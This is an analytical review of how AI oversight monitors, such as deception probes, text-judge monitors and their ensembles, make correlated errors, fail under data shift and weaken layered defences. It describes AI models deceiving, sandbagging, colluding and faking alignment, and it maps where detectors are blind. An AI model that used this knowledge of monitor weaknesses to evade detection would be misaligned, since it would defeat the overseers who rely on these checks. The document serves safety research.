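Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They developed a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies alone. This correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy, especially for models trained to follow instructions.

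They then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The same could happen when a text monitor shares the blind spots of the model it monitors, although this experiment measured factual mistakes, not harmful behaviour.

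#### Training data

Overlapping training data is a plausible explanation for the similarity between different companies' models, but it is hard to test because most companies do not publish their data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not separate them. Correlations between forecasting errors also overstate how much the models share flaws, because even ideal forecasters share errors. If two ideal forecasters correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points.

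#### Difficult cases and doubtful labels

Even independent judges would fail together more often on hard cases than on easy ones. Kohli estimated this effect by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the correlation. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model, and this method would count the resulting shared errors as caused by the judges rather than the question.

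Doubtful labels can also make errors look shared. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average about 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But doubtful labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

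### What the effective number leaves out

The formula describes the variance of an equally weighted average, so it leaves out any gain from better weights. At an error correlation of 0.95, the earlier probe and text monitor would count as only 1.03 monitors. Yet subtracting part of one score from the other cancelled enough noise to improve clearly on the probe alone.

The effective number doesn't measure information either. Of the two invented text monitors that were each as accurate as the probe, the one with independent errors gives an effective number of 2 when paired with the probe and adds 0.182 bits. The one with the same catches as the probe but different false alarms gives an effective number of only 1.45 but adds 0.397 bits.

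The formula also mixes misses with false alarms. In the next table, the probe and the text monitor with the same catches have the same detection and false-alarm rates throughout.

| Cases used | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses only | 1 | 1 |
| Honest responses only | −0.25 | 2.67 |
| All responses, half deceptive | 0.375 | 1.45 |
| All responses, 1% deceptive | −0.24 | 2.62 |

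A developer who calculated the effective number of monitors on traffic in which 1% of responses were deceptive would conclude that the pair was better than two independent monitors, even though the text monitor misses every deceptive response that the probe misses. This happens because harmless cases dominate the calculation when harm is rare. The developer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for harmful and harmless cases and count how often all the monitors miss the same harmful case.

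### Shared errors between probes

These studies used judges that read text. The best evidence on probes comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who trained probes on 15 open models to distinguish true claims from false ones. They compared pairs of probes on different models with pairs of the models' own yes/no answers, and measured how often both members of a pair accepted a false claim. If the two accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with error correlation *r* among those claims, this happens at the rate

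*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The left-hand term is the rate for independent errors, and the rest is the increase caused by correlation. The formula uses only false claims, so it keeps the two types of error separate.

After the researchers adjusted the models' text answers to accept as many claims as the probes did, pairs of text answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' error correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the text answers. The comparison favours the probes' accuracy because only the probes learned from labelled examples.

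Using probes on models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell by less than one point, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. Training two logistic-regression probes on separate halves of the data instead of the same examples also lowered their error correlation, by about 0.04.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for signs of shared errors in the activations. They trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims that both probes had accepted. It did no better than a detector trained on the better model's activations alone.

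Another of their methods finds some shared errors without labels. It gives two detectors a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both detectors accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, this exposed 71% to 85% of shared errors between text answers but only 5% to 39% of those between probes. The probes more often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test cannot detect because the two answers are consistent.

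All of these probes classified factual claims and ran on different models, so the results may not apply to several probes on one model or to a probe paired with a text monitor. The main evidence on pairing a probe with a text monitor is still Cunningham and colleagues' rank correlations, which suggest that such a pair shares fewer errors than two text classifiers do.

Detectors of different types can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with two decision models, which read text but return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On one decision model's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of this agreement may reflect different standards, since most of the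 judges gave lower ratings than people did. Cascades that passed some cases from that decision model to a language model from a vendor's fast, lower-priced tier beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds.

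## Whether combinations survive a change of data

A trained combiner relies on how the monitors' scores varied together in its training data. New data can change that relationship even when each monitor still separates deceptive from honest responses as well as before. Most of the gains reported for combined detectors were measured on data similar to the training data, so they are weak evidence about this risk.

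### Weights that depend on a correlation

If two scores have equal standard deviations, separations *d*₁ and *d*₂, and error correlation *r*, the best weights are proportional to *d*₁ − *r* *d*₂ and *d*₂ − *r* *d*₁. The earlier Gaussian probe and text monitor have separations of 2 and 1.5, so an error correlation of 0.95 gives weights of 0.575 for the probe and −0.400 for the text monitor. The negative weight cancels some of the noise they share.

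If the developer keeps the weights *a* and *b* while the error correlation changes, the separation becomes

*d*′ = (*a* *d*₁ + *b* *d*₂) / √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abr*).

The correlation affects only the noise, which is the denominator of the separation. A lower correlation increases the noise when the weights have opposite signs and reduces it when both are positive. The table compares the noise-cancelling weights with the weights 1 and 0.75, which are best for independent errors. The probe alone has a separation of 2 whatever the correlation.

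| Error correlation in new data | Weights fitted at 0.95 | Weights fitted at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.81 |
| 0.90 | 1.99 | 1.83 |
| 0.80 | 1.57 | 1.88 |
| 0.50 | 1.08 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 2.50 |

A fall in the correlation between the monitors' errors from 0.95 to 0.90 removes the benefit of the text monitor. At 0.5, the combined AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.92 for the probe alone, although neither monitor has become worse. Retraining the weights at that correlation would make both positive and give a separation of 2.08. Weights fitted to independent errors also perform worse when the correlation changes, but never much worse than the probe alone.

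A drop in correlation does more harm if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest responses when the correlation is 0.95. The combination then catches 52% of deceptive responses, compared with 37% for the probe alone. If the correlation drops to 0.5, the combination still catches about half of the deceptive responses, but it flags 15% of the honest ones.

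A developer can watch for this without labels. When nearly all traffic is honest, the correlation between the two scores across all responses is close to their error correlation among honest responses. A sample of 1,000 independent responses is enough to estimate a correlation of 0.9 to within about 0.01. This check would miss a change that affected only deceptive responses.

### When one monitor gets worse

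New data can also make one monitor less accurate. Suppose the probe's separation falls from 2 to 1 while the text monitor's stays at 1.5. If the error correlation is still 0.95 and the combiner keeps the noise-cancelling weights, the combined AUROC drops to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because the combiner now subtracts the better score from the worse one. If the errors are independent and the combiner uses the positive weights, the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the text monitor alone.

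More generally, in terms of partial information decomposition, if one monitor's output turns into pure noise, the pair loses that monitor's unique information and all the synergy. It keeps the redundant information and the other monitor's unique information. Two exact copies of the 80%-accurate probe therefore lose nothing when one fails. The pair with independent errors loses 0.182 of its 0.460 bits, and the monitors of dangerous requests and compliance lose 0.5 of their 0.811 bits.

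Those losses apply only if the developer notices the failure and retrains the combiner. With an "all flag" rule, if a compliance monitor stopped flagging anything, the whole system would stop flagging too.

### Single probes on new data

An early test of probes on new data was encouraging. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence, and noted that the deception was generally obvious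 from the full transcript.

An independent replication in 2026 used three of the original study's sets of responses with five smaller open models, which had one to nine billion parameters. Probes had mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out responses from the set they were trained on, but a mean of 0.468 across 30 tests on a different set. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on deliberate underperformance usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The replication does not refute the results for the larger model, because the small models did not write the responses and the replication averaged activations over different tokens than the original study did.

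Reversing the sign of such a probe would make it useful again, but a developer needs labelled examples of the new kind to know that the sign is wrong. Until then, a reversed probe can bring an ensemble close to chance. In the example with independent errors, suppose the probe's separation falls from 2 to −1, which is an AUROC of 0.24. The weighted sum with its original weights then has an AUROC of 0.53, while the text monitor alone has 0.86.

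#### A contest between lie detectors

Reversals also appeared on larger models. In July 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, entered a lie-detection contest in which 19 teams submitted detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Afterwards, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a varied collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and was significantly reversed on at least one. One of the contest organisers' probes had an AUROC of 0.989 for a Qwen model on the contest's first dataset and 0.480 for the same model on the second.

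Text monitors did better than EleutherAI expected, but their scores could still fall when the data changed. The organisers' baseline judge, a small language model, scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the first dataset and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the second. EleutherAI's researchers raised the second range to 0.86–0.92 by splitting the judge's work into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the monitored model's reply, then rewrote that reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest, with the order of the two possible answers swapped the second time.

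The team also entered a combined detector. It gave equal weight to the text judge and to the monitored model's own assessment of its reply, and it used a linear probe only if the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. This restriction limits the errors the probe can cause on unfamiliar data. The combined detector had a mean AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.926 for the text judge alone. It did better on five of the six combinations of model and dataset and slightly worse on the sixth. These scores don't show how much the probe and the self-assessment each contributed. They are also probably slightly too high, because the team tried about 290 detector modules and submitted repeatedly to the same leaderboard.

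Part of the text judge's success came from knowledge it shared with the monitored model. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 gave the same reply to every question, that it did not know the answer. In half of them, it did know. The transcripts contained no direct sign of this, yet three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. This advantage could disappear if the monitored model knew things that the judge did not.

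#### New styles and new kinds of lie

Probes may fail on new data because the activations no longer contain the information the probes need, or because the activations represent it differently. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Linear probes trained on those tasks still worked well, so the activations still contained the information but represented it differently.

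*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that deception probes rely too heavily on surface features of their training data. A language model looked at examples of what each principal component responded to and picked the components that seemed to represent deception more generally. Probes restricted to these components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice of components on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

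More varied training data can also help. Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, they averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. Probes on larger models had seemed more fragile only because the original training data was narrow.

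New kinds of lie seem to be harder for detectors than new styles. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models fine-tuned to say whether a response was a lie. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Adding more kinds to the training data did not close the gap. Larger models that were only prompted often did better, so a prompted text monitor may be a safer partner for a probe than one fine-tuned on the same examples as the probe.

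### Changes that probes survive

Replacing the monitored model can be less disruptive than changing the data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

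The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. A linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weights, which may be why the probes lost so little accuracy. A combiner that subtracts one layer's score from another's might be more sensitive, because small changes in the two scores could upset the cancellation. The study tested only single probes.

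Changing the dataset lowered the probes' performance far more than changing the model. On the base models, the probes' AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts. Thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts on OR-Bench. In a cascade with one threshold, the remaining 66% to 81% would never reach the text monitor.

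Thresholds may also need adjusting for a new model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that only sounded harmful, while the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. The scores must have shifted in at least some models, even though the AUROCs hardly changed.

#### Probes for particular kinds of deception

A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can train a probe for it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. They trained every probe on the same facts, which Gemma 2 9B processed under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and varied only the instructions between probes. They tested the probes on ten deception datasets.

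| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 |
| One probe for everything, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row overstates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same data they scored it on. They also ran a fairer test on 16 synthetic datasets, each containing one known kind of deception. The probe matched to that kind of deception beat the original probe on 12 of the datasets, but ranked among the top three probes on only eight.

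Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes, but their results show that the 16 probes are much less varied than their names suggest. Scores from one group of six, including the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. If their errors were equally correlated, averaging all six would be equivalent to averaging only about 1.1 independent probes. The 0.85 figure pools all the datasets, so differences between datasets may have raised it.

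### Whether probes with the same training data fail together

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Latent Undertow*. They trained five types of probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at one layer. The probes differed in how many tokens they used and how they combined those tokens. The researchers trained all five on 28 datasets, tested them on a 29th, and repeated this until each dataset had served as the test set.

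On APIGen-MT, a set of 2,500 harmless conversations involving software tools, each of the five probes was right less than 3% of the time. At most 15% of the conversations therefore received any correct verdict, and all five probes wrongly flagged at least 85%. The correlation between the probes' errors could still be close to zero within this dataset, because almost every verdict was wrong. A developer would have to compare several datasets to see that the probes depend on each other.

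The five probes differed in accuracy on other datasets. The last column below gives the largest possible share of cases that all five got wrong, which is the error rate of the best probe.

| Held-out dataset | Least accurate probe | Most accurate probe | All five wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.7% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| BIPIA | 32.9% | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| SafeGuard | 94.4% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

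No probe was best on every dataset. A small neural network that averages over every token did best on AgentDojo but worst on BIPIA. Probes trained on the same data therefore sometimes share almost all their failures and sometimes fail on quite different data.

Typing errors had a similar effect. David and colleagues made about three small edits near the end of each prompt and measured the share of malicious prompts that each probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. This share fell by 12.0 percentage points for a linear probe on the last token, but by only 0.3 for the neural-network probe. With a typo in every second word, it fell by 6.9 points for the linear probe and 16.8 for the neural-network probe. The two probes had different weaknesses because they used different tokens, even though they were trained on the same examples and used the same layer.

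Training on different examples may be a weaker remedy. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that ten probes trained on separate samples of 500 comments had weight vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, and infers that the probes are less likely to fail together. But probes with very different weights can still give nearly identical scores if the weights differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. Separate training examples lowered the error correlation of Gorbett and colleagues' probes only slightly.

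A probe and a text monitor can also share a weakness if both learn the same shortcut. *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that probes for malicious inputs generalise poorly. As Tsatsos describes its results, the probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new data. Long and multi-turn conversations may be another shared weakness. Kramár and colleagues point out that these are difficult for language models in general, which would affect both a text monitor and a probe that uses a language model's activations.

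## Does redundancy weaken defence in depth?

Engineers rely on defence in depth where a single failure would be disastrous. A nuclear power plant needs to run reliably, but it also needs surveillance and emergency plans in case normal operation fails. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each layer of protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which that layer fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Similarly, if a flag from any one monitor is enough to stop a response, a harmful response gets through only when every monitor misses it.

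Overlap between monitors seems to threaten this protection. The worry amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Layers protect only if they fail on different cases.
2. Monitors with the same training data or the same inputs overlap in information.
3. Monitors that overlap in information fail on the same cases.

If this argument were sound, overlap in information would weaken the layers, which would be a reason not to use many of the pairs of monitors that developers already use. In Kramár and colleagues' results for multi-turn conversations, more than four fifths of the information in either monitor's verdicts was redundant.

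### Ten layers and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases, which is far safer than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so the nine extra techniques add no protection.

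To find out which extreme is closer to the truth, they compared seven ways of making AI systems safe. Three fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The other four were debate (AI systems argue in front of a judge), representation engineering (finding and changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty), iterated amplification (a human splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do) and Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains the world but does not act in it).

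Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. The table counts the techniques they marked as vulnerable and leaves out three combinations they marked as unclear.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost | 2 of 7 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 of 7 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 of 7 |
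| AI systems collude with each other | 3 of 7 |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 of 7 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 of 7 |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | 6 of 7 |

The three techniques that fit into current training share almost all their weaknesses, so Dung and Mai consider it risky to rely on them alone. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, so they are a more promising pair if developers can combine them.

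The comparison has limited relevance to monitors because it covers methods of training and design, and Dung and Mai deliberately excluded monitoring. They also looked for general conditions that could affect many techniques, so some of the overlap comes from how they chose those conditions. Their text and table disagree in places. For example, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion according to the text, but to neither according to the table. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

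A more basic limit is that techniques can share a weakness without failing together. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Suppose early deception makes two techniques each fail half the time, independently. Both have the weakness, but at least one still works in three quarters of cases. To judge the risk of joint failure, we need to know how often the techniques fail on the same case, as well as which weaknesses they share.

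### How much a correlated second layer helps

Suppose two monitors each miss a share *p* of harmful cases, and their misses have correlation *r*. By the formula that Gorbett and colleagues used for false claims, both miss the same case at the rate

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10% and independent misses, the joint miss rate is 1%. For illustration, suppose *r* is 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine text judges. That figure covers all wrong answers on language tasks, not only misses of harmful cases. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or 4.5%. This is more than four times the rate for independent monitors, but the second monitor still catches more than half of what the first misses.

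| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 0.40% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

Layers can therefore share many failures and still be worth having, because the second monitor adds some protection unless the correlation is 1. The premise that layers protect only if they fail on different cases is too strong. But correlation limits the benefit. The second monitor misses a share *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of the cases that the first one misses, and this share is never less than *r*. At a correlation of 0.39, adding an equally good monitor cuts misses by a factor of at most about 2.6, however rare the misses are. If each monitor missed 1% of cases independently, the factor would be 100.

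#### Why independent development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the share of all possible versions of a program that would fail on a given input, two versions chosen at random both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

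In one of their examples, no version ever fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of versions fail on each of the rest. A single version fails on about 204 inputs in a million, and by their formula two versions fail together on 6. That is about 145 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but only 1/34 of the rate for a single version. The correlation between the two versions' failures is only 0.03, but when failures are rare, a correlation that small can make an estimate that assumes independence wrong by a factor of a hundred.

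Differences in difficulty can also help a developer if the cases that are difficult for one monitor are easier for another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Its general formula allows different cases to be difficult for each system, which makes the extra term the covariance between their chances of failure. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of one half of the harmful cases and 18% of the other half, or 10% overall, and a second monitor has the same two miss rates. If the same half is difficult for both monitors, 1.64% of harmful cases get past both. If opposite halves are difficult, only 0.36% do, compared with 1% if the monitors failed independently.

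Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failures by the rate expected if the monitors failed independently. This ratio has to be read alongside the miss rates. At a correlation of 0.39, the ratio is 4.5 for two monitors that each miss 10% and about 40 for two that each miss 1%, even though the second monitor catches a slightly larger share of the first one's misses when the miss rate is 1%.

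#### Programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. The researchers gave the same missile-interceptor specification to agents built on 23 models and had each write programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

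Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent these shared failures. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and that nearly all the voting failures came from groups that included at least two of those 18. Voting therefore removed almost all the individual mistakes but not the one that the 18 programs shared.

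Defence in depth tolerates shared errors better than a majority vote does, because one correct layer is enough. Knight and Leveson mention a system of this kind at Swedish State Railways, where two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. If the same rule applied to Ron and colleagues' programs, a trio would fail on the 419 inputs only if all three members came from the group of 18. That is true of fewer than 5% of trios, so the average number of failures would fall to about 20. Three layers would keep most of their benefit even though more than a third of the programs share a mistake. There would also be more false alarms, like the needless red lights in Gothenburg.

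### Shared training data and shared inputs

The second premise, that monitors with the same data or inputs overlap in information, is mostly right. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, a parent model, training methods, surrounding software, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a different company's model changes the training methods and usually the parent model, but both companies may have trained on much the same public text. A conventional program with fixed rules differs from a language model in its method of checking, so it can be a more independent check on the kinds of fault its rules cover. Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that AI systems with much in common fail together across writing, defending and testing, because nobody has yet measured this for all three roles.

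Checks that share an input can be completely dependent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose developers checked its results by two routes. Both routes imported the same table of constants, which gave some status codes the wrong meaning, so they could never disagree about those codes. Someone found the errors only by reading the documentation that defined the codes. For monitors, the corresponding risk is misleading evidence. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors reading the same evidence are misled together.

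Shared training data has less predictable effects: David and colleagues' five probes all failed on one new dataset but differed widely on another.

Monitors can also overlap in information because they are accurate, even if they share no data or inputs. Suppose half of a set of test cases are harmful, and two monitors each misclassify 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the harmless ones. Each provides 0.919 bits about whether a case is harmful. The label contains only 1 bit, so the two must share at least 0.919 + 0.919 − 1 = 0.838 bits, unless we allow negative synergy.

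### Overlap in information without shared misses

The third premise fails for the same reason. If those two monitors make independent errors, they both miss one harmful case in 10,000. Together they provide 0.979 bits of information. Under any definition with non-negative parts, at least 0.860 bits of this is redundant, which is 94% of what either monitor provides alone. The monitors are therefore almost completely redundant in the information-theoretic sense, even though they are close to ideal as two layers of defence.

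Two identical monitors that each miss 1 in 100 harmful cases would both miss the same 1 in 100, a hundred times as often as two monitors with the same error rates that err independently. Yet the minimum-synergy decomposition gives both pairs the same redundancy, because only the synergy depends on whether the monitors err together.

Conversely, weak monitors can have little redundancy and still often fail together. Suppose two monitors each catch one in ten harmful cases and never raise a false alarm. Each provides only 0.052 bits of information about whether a case is harmful, so their redundancy can't be larger than that. If they catch the same cases, both miss the other nine in ten harmful cases.

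| Pair of monitors | Each misses | Redundant information (bits) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, independent errors | 1% | 0.919 | 0.01% |
| Accurate, identical verdicts | 1% | 0.919 | 1% |
| Weak, independent catches | 90% | 0.052 | 81% |
| Weak, identical verdicts | 90% | 0.052 | 90% |

Two monitors share redundant information mostly because they are right about the same cases, which is what a developer wants from both. A developer who rejected every monitor that overlapped with an existing one would therefore reject the accurate monitors first. Defence in depth weakens when one monitor is more likely to miss a case that the other has missed.

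Joint gain is a better warning sign than redundancy because it is zero when one monitor exactly copies another, but it is still unreliable. The earlier text monitor missed exactly the same deceptive responses as the probe, yet the pair had a joint gain of 0.397 bits, entirely because they raised false alarms on different responses.

#### False alarms that coincide

Dependence among false alarms can even strengthen the layers. When either of two monitors can stop a response, every harmless response that at least one of them flags is a false alarm for the system. If both flag the same harmless responses, the second monitor adds no new false alarms, so the developer can lower the thresholds to catch more harmful responses.

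Suppose a developer runs two monitors and can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless responses in total. Each monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the means for harmful and harmless responses 3 standard deviations apart. If the false alarms are independent, each monitor can flag only about 0.5% of harmless responses, and at that threshold it misses 33.5% of harmful ones. If the false alarms coincide completely, each can flag the full 1%, and it then misses 25.0%. Assuming independent misses in both cases, both monitors miss 11.3% of harmful responses when false alarms are independent and 6.3% when they coincide.

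The best pair for this rule therefore has false alarms that overlap as much as possible and misses that overlap as little as possible. The advice about false alarms would change under a different rule, such as one that requires both monitors to flag a response.

### Rare harms measured in bits

Mutual information is an average over all cases, so it gives little weight to rare events. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the label has an entropy of only 0.0015 bits, which is the most information that even a perfect monitor can provide about it.

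Suppose a system of monitors misses 1% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. The table compares two ways to improve it. The first cuts the miss rate to 0.01%, as replacing an identical second monitor with an independent one might do. The second halves the false alarm rate to 0.5%.

| System | Misses | False alarms | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 1% | 0.00065 |
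| Far fewer misses | 0.01% | 1% | 0.00066 |
| Half the false alarms | 1% | 0.5% | 0.00075 |

Halving the false alarms adds nearly seven times as much information as eliminating 99% of the misses, because false alarms create most of the uncertainty when harm is rare. In the original system, only about one flag in a hundred points to real harm. But if a single miss could be catastrophic, a developer who compared the two improvements only by the information they add would wrongly choose to halve the false alarms.

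Testing on a balanced set of cases helps only partly. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the two accurate monitors with independent errors provide 0.06 bits more than two identical ones. That difference is easier to measure, but most of it comes from cases in which the monitors disagree, which indicate uncertainty. To see directly that joint misses are a hundred times rarer, a developer has to count them among the harmful cases.

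### Three or more layers

Miss rates and pairwise correlations determine how often two monitors both fail, but not how often three all fail. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful cases and each pair misses 1% together, so that every pairwise correlation is zero. If all the misses are independent, all three monitors fail on 0.1% of harmful cases. With the same pairwise figures, it is also possible that all three never fail together, or that whenever any two fail, the third does too. In the last case, all three miss 1% of harmful cases, and the third monitor catches nothing that the first two both miss.

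In real systems, assuming independence can underestimate joint failures much more for larger groups than for pairs. Two or more of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicted. Three or more failed together on 704 of the million tests, when the programs' individual failure rates and independence would predict fewer than one.

For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how redundant programs fail. Ten monitors can form 1,023 groups of one or more, and each group has its own rate of joint misses. The individual miss rates and pairwise correlations determine only 55 of these rates.

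#### Common causes

Reliability engineers model this problem as common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components at once. The simplest model uses a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) adjusts 31 different failure models to have the same pairwise beta factor, so the pairwise figure does not identify the right model.

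The choice of model matters more as the number of layers grows. The following table again uses Dung and Mai's layers, which each fail 10% of the time, but now with a correlation of 0.39 between every pair. In the common-cause model, every layer misses the same 4.2% of harmful cases, and the layers make independent errors on the rest. In the graded model, the chance of a miss varies smoothly from easy cases to hard ones, following a beta distribution.

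| Layers | All fail, independent | All fail, graded difficulty | All fail, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6% | 4.2% |

With graded difficulty, every new layer catches some of the cases that the others miss. When failures have a common cause, however, two layers provide almost all the protection that ten would, so a developer would do better to look for the cause than to add another monitor of the same kind. Both models give failure rates far above Dung and Mai's one in 10 billion but well below the 10% of a single layer.

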